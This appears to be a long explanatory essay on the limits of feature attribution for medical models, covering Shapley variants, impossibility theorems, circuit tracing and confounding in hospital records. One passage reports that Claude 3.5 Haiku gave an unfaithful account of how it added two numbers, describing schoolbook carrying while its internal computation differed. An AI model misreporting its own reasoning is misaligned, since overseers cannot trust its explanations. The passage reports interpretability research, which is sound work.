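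Conditional Shapley values use the average output among patients who share the known inputs. Of the 300 patients with a fast heart rate, 100 have a fever, so the average output for the 300 is (100 × 0.45 + 200 × 0.075) / 300 = 0.20. Revealing heart rate first raises the average output from 0.15 to 0.20. Revealing it after fever doesn't change the output, so heart rate gets the average of 0.05 and 0, which is 0.025. Fever gets the other 0.275.

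Marginal Shapley values draw the unknown inputs from the whole population, whatever the known ones are. A fast heart rate then carries no information about fever, so heart rate scores 0 and fever scores 0.30. In symbols, the two choices are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where *x* is this patient, *X* is a patient drawn at random from the population, and *S̄* contains the inputs that are not in *S*. They agree when the inputs are independent of one another, which medical measurements seldom are.

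Chen and colleagues call the marginal kind "interventional" because the calculation sets some of the model's inputs from outside. It only changes entries in a record, though, and nothing in the patient.

They also found the effect in data from a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, and its marginal score was zero. Conditional values gave it some of the credit and reduced the shares of the actual inputs, because it is correlated with them.

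Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some find credit for an unused input paradoxical, while others want it because it can expose indirect influence. For instance, a bank might remove ethnicity from a model's inputs but leave in a postcode that stands in for it. Both kinds of value also have a practical drawback. Conditional values require an estimate of how all the inputs depend on one another, which is a second model that could be wrong. Marginal values require running the model on patients who could not exist, such as one whose diastolic blood pressure is higher than the systolic, and training does not ensure sensible outputs for such patients.

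Chen and colleagues argue that marginal values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data, so the choice depends on the purpose. They tested the claim about conditional values on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. Part of this advantage arose because the kind of model they used tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The elastic net, another common kind of model, spreads its weights over the group, so its marginal values spread the credit too.

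Marginal values are the better choice for finding out what this particular model did, because an input that the model ignores always scores zero. However, an input can also score zero even though the model uses it.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

A doctor who misreads a SHAP value for age, as in the heart disease example, uses the score to predict how the model's output would change if age changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a broad class of methods and models, such predictions may be no better than guessing.

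The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the reference output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

There are also two assumptions about the setting. First, the input must vary continuously around the patient's value, and the reference population must include some values outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, for any behaviour someone specifies near the patient, the family of possible models must contain models that behave that way there and consist of two linear pieces everywhere else. Ordinary neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption.

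Now suppose a user has to decide between two descriptions of the model near this patient, for example that the output rises with temperature or that it falls, and can see only the attribution scores. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of switching to the second when that is true. Both are worst-case figures, calculated for whichever model makes the user's rule perform worst. The theorem states that, for every possible rule,

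$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

No way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin or always giving the same answer. A coin toss is right with probability 0.5 whether the true answer is yes or no, while a fixed answer is always right in one case and always wrong in the other.

A model with one input shows why. Suppose its output rises with temperature around the patient's 39.0 °C, where it is 0.60, and averages 0.15 overall. Completeness requires the score to be the difference, 0.45. We can change the model so that a slightly higher temperature lowers the output instead, keeping the output at 39.0 °C the same and adjusting outputs at distant temperatures to bring the average back to 0.15. The score is still 0.45. The general proof uses the same method for models with many inputs, changing the model far from the patient to give the score any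 chosen value. These distant changes don't affect a gradient, which depends only on the model's behaviour right beside the patient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to an input, the gradient correctly identifies whether the output is sensitive to that input.

The result does not apply to linear models, where the common methods get the direction right, or to the yes-or-no inputs of the worked example. It also covers only the worst case, so it leaves open how SHAP does on the models that training usually produces. To try to fill this gap, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that even in a very simple family of curves, *axⁿ* − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, the score's sign disagrees with the true direction at least a quarter of the time for certain references. They also ran experiments on five tabular data sets and three image data sets. For each, they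 trained ten neural networks, took 20 test cases, and found the true answers by shifting one input at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

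These experiments weaken the defence that real networks are better behaved than the ones in the proof, though they used small networks and a particular pair of tasks. The practical way to learn what the model would output at another temperature is to run it at that temperature. Testing a model this way can take many runs. By the paper's calculation, checking whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a fairly smooth model, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, takes roughly 20,000.

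The models in the theorem's proof need only two linear pieces outside the region of interest. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is therefore unfair to dismiss the theorem as unsurprising on the grounds that nobody expects a simple summary to capture a highly complicated model. The paper itself finds that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and that scores for whole groups can succeed.

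### Inputs that guarantee the output

Another criticism, based on logic, is that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compare Shapley values with abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever the other inputs are, and from which nothing can be dropped without losing the guarantee. An input that belongs to no such set is irrelevant to the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that an irrelevant input also never belongs to a smallest set of changes that would alter the output.

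A model with two inputs shows how this can happen. It outputs 0.30 for every patient with a fever. Without a fever, it outputs 0.40 if the heart rate is fast and 0 if it is normal. All four kinds of patient are equally common, so the average output is 0.25. For a patient with both a fever and a fast heart rate, the fever guarantees the output of 0.30, whatever the heart rate. Yet fever scores 0, because revealing it first adds 0.05, revealing it second subtracts 0.05, and the score is the average of the two. Heart rate adds 0.10 if revealed first and nothing if revealed second, so it scores 0.05.

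A defender of Shapley values can reply that the arithmetic is correct. Heart rate does affect this model's output for some patients, and a Shapley value averages over starting points at which the fever is not yet known. This describes the score fairly, but a defender who says it concedes the critics' main point, that the scores do not rank inputs by how much this prediction depends on them. Changing the reference to a patient with neither sign does not help in the two-input case, because fever then scores 0.10 and heart rate 0.20. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates the reply that other definitions of Shapley values might avoid the problem, and answers that the number of counterexamples is already very large. That number does not establish, however, how often the ranking is wrong in models that hospitals actually train.

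*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) proposes using abductive explanations to audit diagnostic models. The audit starts from critical symptoms, each of which is enough by itself for a doctor to make a positive diagnosis. If a patient has a critical symptom and the model's output is negative, the model has misclassified the patient. If the output is positive, the algorithm sets the symptom aside and checks whether the remaining inputs guarantee the same output. If they do, the model could have reached the diagnosis without the symptom, and the audit counts the case as misaligned with clinical reasoning.

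The guarantee improves on a score because the stated inputs fix the output for every possible patient who shares them. But the audit built on it is stricter than it may seem. A model that would diagnose a patient from either the critical symptom or a convincing set of other findings fails the test for a patient who has both, although few doctors would object to the extra evidence. The audit is also too lenient in one respect. If a model required both the critical symptom and a Tuesday admission, its diagnosis of a patient admitted on a Tuesday would pass, because the only abductive explanation contains the symptom. The fault would show up only in patients the model missed on other days.

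Abductive explanations also depend on the risk threshold the hospital chooses. In the worked example, fever alone guarantees an alarm for the patient with both signs if the threshold is 0.25, but both signs are needed if it is 0.50. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that finding these sets of inputs can be slow in large models. The guarantee also covers every possible combination of inputs, including some that no patient could have. Sonna and Grastien suggest using constraints from the training data to exclude those combinations.

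Like Shapley values, an abductive explanation cannot distinguish between models that produce the same outputs in different ways. The lookup table and the scoring program have the same outputs, so every set of inputs that guarantees an output in one also guarantees it in the other. The explanation lists fever and fast heart rate but not the inflammation variable.

### Testing a hypothesis about the route

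An explanation is faithful if it is true of what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful without anyone noticing. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods may measure slightly different things, but a user who sees only one of them cannot notice the disagreement. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones and compared the saliency maps from before and after. Some kinds of map hardly changed, so they could not have been showing what the classifier had learned.

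Some researchers try to explain a model faithfully in terms that people can understand. An X-ray classifier receives thousands of pixels, which individually mean nothing to a radiologist. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) therefore used labels such as "fluid around the lung". They added the classifier's prediction as one more variable and used statistical tests to infer a causal graph. In the graph, an ordinary arrow runs to the prediction from each label that causes it, and a double-headed arrow marks a label linked to the prediction only by an unmeasured confounder. An importance score does not distinguish these two cases. However, the method relies on patterns in the data, and the researchers describe the graph as a deliberately coarse approximation to the real computation.

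Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about a network's internal computation. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A researcher proposes a simple causal model of the computation and identifies the part of the network that might represent each variable in the model. The researcher then swaps internal states between inputs and checks whether the network behaves as the simple model predicts.

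Suppose someone has trained a network to reproduce the four outputs, and a researcher suspects that a certain group of neurons carries the inflammation total. The researcher runs the network on a patient with only a fever and records the activity of that group. Next, the researcher runs it on a patient with only a fast heart rate, whose normal output is 0.15, and pastes in the recorded activity partway through. The output depends on what the neurons carry:

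| What the group of neurons carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The inflammation total | 0.30 |
| Only whether there is a fever | 0.60 |
| Only whether the heart rate is fast | 0.05 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 0.15 |

If the neurons represent the total, the pasted activity replaces the original one point with two. If they represent only fever, the network now computes its output from both a fever and a fast heart rate, so it outputs 0.60. No test of inputs and outputs could distinguish these cases, because the network's ordinary behaviour is the same in all of them. The researcher repeats the swap for many pairs of patients and reports how often the simple model predicted the result.

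Someone has to think of the simple model first, which is easy when there are only two inputs but difficult for a language model that can generate text about almost anything.

### A case of pre-eclampsia

Researchers can use attribution graphs to find a route through the model without guessing it in advance. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaces parts of the model with a second network trained to approximate them. The second network's units are internal features, patterns of activity that often stand for one recognisable concept. Researchers can then calculate how strongly each active internal feature drives the later ones, and draw the result as a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer.

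In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, using 30 million internal features. One prompt describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure, but the prompt never names the disease.

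The graph contained an intermediate step between the patient's condition and these answers. The model could have produced them without that step if words like "30 weeks" and "headache" tend to appear near "visual disturbances" in medical writing. In the graph, internal features for the patient's condition activated a group of features for pre-eclampsia, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure next. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms of the disease, including the two in the answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were also active.

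To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia group in the original model. The internal features for its symptoms became less active, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. The changed answer is better evidence than the reduced activity, because the technique fixes activity in the earlier layers. Some of the effects on other features therefore match the graph by construction, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge.

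The researchers also did a swap much like those in causal abstraction. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. When they suppressed the model's internal features for Texas and activated the ones for California, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

A feature attribution for the pre-eclampsia prompt might have given high scores to the pregnancy and the blood pressure, which would have been correct. The graph also shows that these inputs influenced the answer through a diagnosis, and that the model also represented a rival diagnosis. But the graph still explains only why the model gave its answer. A student who wanted to know how pre-eclampsia disturbs a woman's sight would find a link between the disease and the symptom, but nothing about narrowed blood vessels in the retina or swelling in the brain.

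A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match the computation that produced it. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and traced two parallel routes inside the model. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that it ended in 5, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That explanation is highly plausible, because schools teach addition this way, but it is not faithful to what the model did. An explanation that a language model writes from a list of attribution scores can be plausible and unfaithful in the same way.

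### How far one traced route can be trusted

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, a philosophical analysis from September 2026, Queloz and Beckmann use the pre-eclampsia case to ask when a doctor should trust a model's answer. They accept that the model reached its answer through the diagnosis, and that its internal links mirror the real connections between the disease and its symptoms. But they conclude that this warrants only local trust, for this type of diagnosis in this type of case, because the links are specific to their subject. Someone who has seen the pre-eclampsia links doesn't yet know how the model handles kidney stones.

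Their example of a route that justifies wider trust comes from another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which researchers found uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. Because the procedure does not depend on the subject, evidence that it works for one subject is some evidence that it works for the others. Nobody has shown that medical diagnosis in these models works in this general way, and one of Lindsey and colleagues' cases gives reason for caution. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model they studied sensibly proposed asking about chest pain. But its internal features for blocked coronary arteries received only weak input from any of his symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing that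 diagnosis with heart failure.

The graphs are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes that still capture only a small part of what the model was doing. Anything the replacement network fails to reproduce appears in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. These patterns determine how information moves between words, so the method cannot explain why the model drew on one part of a prompt and not another. And because a graph traces active internal features, it is poorly suited to explaining why other features were inactive, which a doctor will want to know if a model misses a diagnosis.

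Even a complete graph would leave a further problem, because a model may have several routes to the same answer. In the Dallas example, a direct link from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the route through Texas. The pre-eclampsia "feature" is itself a group of internal features that the researchers put under one label by hand. Queloz and Beckmann describe a more systematic test from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which searched the older language model GPT-2 for a circuit, a small set of connections that could perform a task with all the others switched off. It then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same connections. If the task depended on one circuit, the searches should have kept finding it, but twenty searches found several circuits with little overlap. Three connections at first seemed to form a common core, but the model could still do the task another way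 when the search excluded any one of them.

Research in 2025 had already raised doubts, in simpler settings, about whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the swapping test on the same network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, almost any algorithm fits almost any network if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated rules to locate a variable inside it. On a language task, they got perfect swapping-test scores from a model with random weights that could not do the task. A successful swap is therefore strong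 evidence only when the rule for locating the variable is simple, or when the researcher fixed it in advance and then tested it on new cases.

Suppressing the internal pre-eclampsia features did change the model's answer, so they were part of the cause on that occasion. But this doesn't show that the model always uses that route. Queloz and Beckmann call the corresponding mistake the localisation fallacy, in which people find one sound circuit and assume that an answer produced without it must be unsound. A hospital that monitored only the pre-eclampsia route would raise a false alarm whenever the model reached the right question by another sound route.

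## Why can the same attribution fit different causes?

Even if researchers could trace every route through a model, they would learn only how it turns fever and a fast heart rate into a risk of 0.60. They would not learn why the two signs go with infection, which depends on what happens in patients' bodies. Several explanations fit the records the model learned from, and these can imply different effects for the same treatment.

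### Three causal graphs for one table

Each of these causal graphs fits the 1,000 patients in the worked example exactly:

- Graph A: infection causes both signs, and fever also speeds up the heart.
- Graph B: infection causes both signs, and a fast heart rate also raises the temperature.
- Graph C: fever causes infection, and fever and infection both cause a fast heart rate.

We can check a graph against the table by following its arrows and multiplying the shares of patients at each step. In the table, 60 of the 1,000 patients, or 0.06, have an infection and both signs. In graph A, 15% of patients have an infection, 60% of those have a fever, and two-thirds of the infected patients with a fever have a fast heart rate, which gives 0.15 × 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.06. Graph C starts with fever. In it, 20% of patients have a fever, 45% of those have an infection, and two-thirds of the patients with both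 have a fast heart rate, which gives 0.20 × 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.06. Graph B gives the same figure, and the three graphs also agree on every other combination. This is because each graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, and a graph like that can reproduce any table of three variables, so more patient records, however many, would not help anyone choose between the graphs.

The model's outputs and the Shapley values come from the same table, so whichever graph is true, fever has a Shapley value of 0.35 relative to a patient with neither sign.

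The graphs differ over what happens when a doctor brings down the temperature without directly treating the infection or the heart, which is the intervention do(fever = no):

| | Graph A (fever speeds the heart) | Graph B (fast heart raises temperature) | Graph C (fever causes infection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection among the 200 patients with fever, before cooling | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Infection among the same patients, after cooling | 45% | 45% | 7.5% |
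| Fast heart rate among infected patients, if all have a fever | 67% | 60% | 67% |
| Fast heart rate among infected patients, if none has a fever | 50% | 60% | 50% |

Of the 60 infected patients without a fever, 30 (50%) have a fast heart rate, and of the 90 with a fever, 60 (67%) do. In graph A, this difference is the effect of the fever. In graph B, heart rate affects temperature, so cooling the patients does not change their heart rates, and 90 of the 150 (60%) have a fast one with or without cooling. The 7.5% under graph C is the infection rate among patients without fever. If graph C were correct, a hospital could expect to cure five out of six infections by lowering the fever with paracetamol.

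The table doesn't rule out graph C, but a doctor can reject it because bacteria enter from outside and multiply before the temperature rises, and because a sauna heats the body without causing an infection. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) make a similar judgement about white blood cells. A high count is a quick way to spot a likely bacterial infection, but the bacteria, not the count, make the patient ill.

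Choosing between graphs A and B requires more detailed knowledge. Warm blood directly speeds up the heart's pacemaker, which supports an arrow from fever to heart rate. People whose hearts race because of an electrical fault do not usually develop a fever, and this counts against an arrow from heart rate to fever. Doctors could also test the two graphs by giving paracetamol to a randomly chosen half of a group of infected patients with fever and comparing the two halves' heart rates.

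Data can rule out some graphs. If infection caused both signs and no arrow joined them, a fast heart rate would be equally common among infected patients with and without fever, and in the table it is not. But an unmeasured common cause, such as the severity of the illness, could explain the difference without an arrow between the signs. With stronger assumptions, software can sometimes work out the arrows' directions from data alone. *cc-Shapley* uses such an algorithm on simulated systems in which every effect is linear and the random noise does not follow a bell curve. Yes-or-no signs in a hospital table do not meet these conditions.

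### Why breakfast can seem to protect against diabetes

Fever is at least associated with infection. An input can also earn a large score when it has no association with the disease at all. In an example from *cc-Shapley*, a patient comes for a diabetes test after ignoring the instruction to skip breakfast. The blood glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where *C* is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, *Y* is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and *U* is random variation with a standard deviation of 10. Of all patients, 15% have diabetes. Breakfasts average 60 g of carbohydrate, with a standard deviation of 25 g, and people with diabetes eat the same breakfasts as everyone else. In the causal graph, one arrow runs from breakfast to glucose and another from diabetes to glucose, and no arrow joins breakfast and diabetes.

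Suppose the reading is 140. After a breakfast with 60 g of carbohydrate, patients without diabetes average 85 + 24 = 109 and patients with diabetes average 149. The reading is much closer to 149, so diabetes is very likely. After 110 g, the two averages are 129 and 169, and the same reading now points to a healthy patient who ate a lot. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability:

$$P(Y=1\mid G,C)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4\,(G-0.4C-109.34)}}$$

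At a reading of 140, this is 93.5% after 60 g of carbohydrate and 0.5% after 110 g.

The two probabilities are for different patients with the same reading, and the larger breakfast has not protected anyone. If the patient who ate 60 g had eaten 110 g instead, the reading would have been 160, and the formula would still give 93.5%.

The Shapley values do not show this. For example, a model that outputs the correct probabilities is given a patient with a glucose reading of 140 after a breakfast containing 110 g of carbohydrate. The reference output is the population average, 0.15. Revealing breakfast first leaves the output at 0.15, because breakfast alone does not help predict diabetes. Revealing glucose first raises the output to 0.614, and revealing breakfast then lowers it to 0.005. Breakfast's score is the average of 0 and −0.609, or about −0.305, while glucose scores 0.160. Anyone who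 read breakfast's score as a causal effect would recommend a bigger breakfast to lower the risk of diabetes.

This distortion is called collider bias, and the collider here is glucose. Breakfast is also a suppressor variable, an input that improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another input. In this example, breakfast accounts for half of the variance in glucose among patients with the same diabetes status. Subtracting 0.4*C* from the glucose reading removes that half and makes diabetes easier to detect, so deleting breakfast from the model's inputs would make its predictions worse.

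*cc-Shapley* points out that suppression arises most naturally when the model predicts a cause from its effects. Diagnosis is usually like this, because a doctor infers a disease from the symptoms and test results it produces.

Collider bias can also reverse the sign of a real cause's attribution. In another of the paper's simulations, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes and also directly raises two blood sugar measurements. On its own, a high body mass index counts towards diabetes. Once the model also has the sugar measurements, the Shapley values for a high body mass index count against diabetes, because it already accounts for some of the patient's high sugar and so makes that sugar weaker evidence of the disease. An input with a negative score may therefore prevent the disease, be unrelated to it, or cause it.

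These simulations use invented equations, but the paper reports a similar pattern in a causal model fitted to real measurements of proteins in cells. When the researchers scored the protein PKC alone, high levels of it went with slightly higher levels of the target protein, but PKC's Shapley values were mixed or even negative in the context of the other proteins. The causal graph contains several colliders between PKC and the target.

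Scoring each input alone, by comparing the disease rate at a given value of the input with the overall rate, gives breakfast a score of zero but misses information that exists only in combinations. For example, a complication might follow a transplant whenever donor and recipient differ in a marker that half of all people carry. Knowing only whether the donor has the marker leaves the risk at 50%, and the same is true for the recipient, so both inputs score zero even though together they predict the complication perfectly. Scoring inputs alone also cannot distinguish the three graphs for infection, because fever has the same association with infection in all of them.

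### When the records reflect the care

Hospital records add a further difficulty because they describe what doctors did as well as what was wrong with the patients. In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who were safe to treat at home. One program learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

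The doctors supplied that explanation. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the project, says that the researchers took the rule to the next project meeting, and the doctors answered that most of these patients had probably gone straight into hospital. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The difference matters for deciding whom to send home, because sending these patients home would remove the benefit if intensive care saved them, whereas a patient who has already arrived early might keep some of it if early arrival was the cause.

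The researchers decided not to use their most accurate models, neural networks, on real patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they did not know what similar patterns the networks might have learned. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can see exactly how asthma changes the predicted risk. Asthma lowered it again, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but the model could not show whether that was the cause.

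On the doctors' account, asthma did lower the chance of death in those hospitals, because it led to better care. The asthma rule is therefore not quite a case of correlation without causation, though people often cite it as one. Asthma would raise the chance of death if doctors withheld that care, which they might do if a model rated these patients as low risk. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) accordingly describes such a model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen under the usual care, whereas a doctor has to decide what care to give.

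The repair also needs outside knowledge. An expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But if nearly all the patients with asthma received intensive care, the expert can't tell from their records how much to raise it.

In other cases, an input predicts the outcome without affecting it, directly or indirectly. Agniel and colleagues studied laboratory tests from 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each test, they compared how well the result and the timing predicted whether a patient would be alive about three years later. Timing included information such as the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test. It predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where at least one of the two improved on predictions from age, sex and race.

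Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm and 93.0% of those with an abnormally low one at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient, so severe illness leads to both the early test and the lower survival rate. Moving every test to the afternoon would not save anyone, even though the hour might get a high attribution score in a model that included it.

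Whether having a test goes with higher or lower survival depends on why doctors order it. Having had a test went with lower survival for 211 of the 272 tests in the study, but with higher survival for 22, including cholesterol tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. Hospital inpatients have more early-morning tests, so Agniel and colleagues checked whether the type of care explained the pattern for white cell counts. It explained only part of it. Other studies of laboratory data face the same problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists among its sources of bias that sicker patients have more tests and that doctors often order tests because they already suspect something.

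Treatments are the hardest inputs to interpret, because doctors choose them according to how ill the patient is. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death and other outcomes in intensive-care patients with sepsis. Of these, 64 used an explanation method, most often SHAP. Vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, were among the predictors the studies highlighted most often.

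Suppose that only the sickest patients receive a vasopressor, and that 50% of them die, compared with 10% of everyone else. The drug might have cut the death rate among the sickest from 60% to 50%, or it might have raised it from 40% to 50%. Both cases would produce the same records, so a model trained on them would be the same, and so would its attributions. Doctors call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the drug also affects the outcome. Mazza and colleagues warn that vasopressor dose may be subject to it, and that lactate and mechanical ventilation may likewise reflect the severity or course of the illness. Including measures of severity among the inputs reduces the problem only as far as those measures capture what the doctor saw at the bedside.

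### Comparing scores with known effects

Researchers often read attributions as facts about the world anyway. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that, of 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model, 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. One paper claimed to have found what makes hotel guests satisfied.

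Ragodos and colleagues then tested such conclusions on simulated data with simple linear relationships. The scores often had the wrong sign, even when the inputs were independent and the model predicted well. This is partly for a reason unrelated to causes. A SHAP value reflects how far an input is above or below its average, so an input that raises the outcome gets a negative score whenever its value is below average. Dividing the score by that difference reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

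Confounding is harder to correct. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation, simulates 10,000 customers whose subscriptions are due for renewal. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, who helped create SHAP, wrote the equations that determine who renews, so they know the true effect of every input. They then trained a model to predict renewal from eight inputs, leaving out how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer ran into.

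| Input | Apparent effect on renewal, from SHAP | True effect | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising spend | Positive | None | The company spends more on heavy users and after a recent upgrade |
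| Sales calls | Positive, but too small | Positive | The model gives some of the credit to other interactions, which the calls bring about |
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive | No important difference, because it is independent of the other variables |

An engineer would immediately question the idea that reporting bugs makes customers stay. The advertising result is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. A company could spend more on advertising and discover the mistake only when the extra spending failed to bring in renewals.

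An analyst can correct the mistake about advertising with the same data, because the model's inputs include both confounders (monthly usage and time since the last upgrade). Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, in which one model predicts advertising spend from the other inputs and another predicts renewal from those same inputs. The analyst then checks whether customers who received more advertising than predicted also renewed more often than predicted. The method correctly found no evidence of an effect (*p* = 0.85).

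But the analyst has to know which inputs to adjust for. Monthly usage influences advertising, so the analysis should adjust for it. Interactions with a customer result partly from sales calls, so adjusting for them would hide some of the calls' effect. In the data, both pairs look like inputs that carry overlapping information. Dillon and colleagues suggest adjusting when in doubt, because leaving out a confounder can create an effect that does not exist, while adjusting for a consequence usually hides or splits a real one. Colliders are an exception, as in the breakfast and diabetes example.

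Even after adjusting for all seven other inputs, double machine learning wrongly estimates that discounts strongly discourage renewal, because nobody recorded how much each customer needed the product. To find the true effect, the company would have to measure that need or something closely related to it, or offer discounts at random.

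## What does a causal graph add to an attribution?

When the reference is the population average, ordinary Shapley values for the patient with both signs are 0.30 for fever and 0.15 for heart rate, whichever sign causes the other. But if fever raises heart rate, some of heart rate's share arguably belongs to fever. Several methods now take a causal graph as an additional input and use it to divide the credit.

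### Setting the inputs instead of observing them

In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Tom Heskes and colleagues kept the Shapley formula but changed *v*(*S*), the output when only the inputs in *S* are known:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The marginal version only changes entries in the patient's record. In the causal version, we imagine an intervention that sets the known inputs in the patient's body, work out how the other inputs would change according to the graph, and then run the model on the result.

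In graph A, where fever speeds up the heart, giving everyone a fever leaves the infection rate at 15%. Among patients with a fever, two-thirds of the infected and 36.4% of the uninfected (40 of 110) have a fast heart rate. The share with a fast heart rate therefore becomes 0.15 × 0.667 + 0.85 × 0.364 = 0.409. The model outputs 0.60 for patients with a fast heart rate and 0.30 for the rest, so its average output is 0.423. Giving everyone a fast heart rate does not change anyone's temperature in graph A, so 20% still have a fever and the average output is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.24.

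So fever adds 0.423 − 0.15 = 0.273 if it comes first and 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 if it comes second, an average of 0.316. Heart rate adds 0.09 and 0.177 in the same two cases, an average of 0.134.

In graph B, the arrow runs from heart rate to fever, so setting a fever now leaves the share of patients with a fast heart rate at 30%. Setting a fast heart rate raises the share with a fever to 0.15 × 0.667 + 0.85 × 0.190 = 0.262.

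| | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing set | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| After setting fever | 0.423 | 0.390 |
| After setting fast heart rate | 0.240 | 0.268 |
| After setting both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fever's score | 0.316 | 0.286 |
| Heart rate's score | 0.134 | 0.164 |

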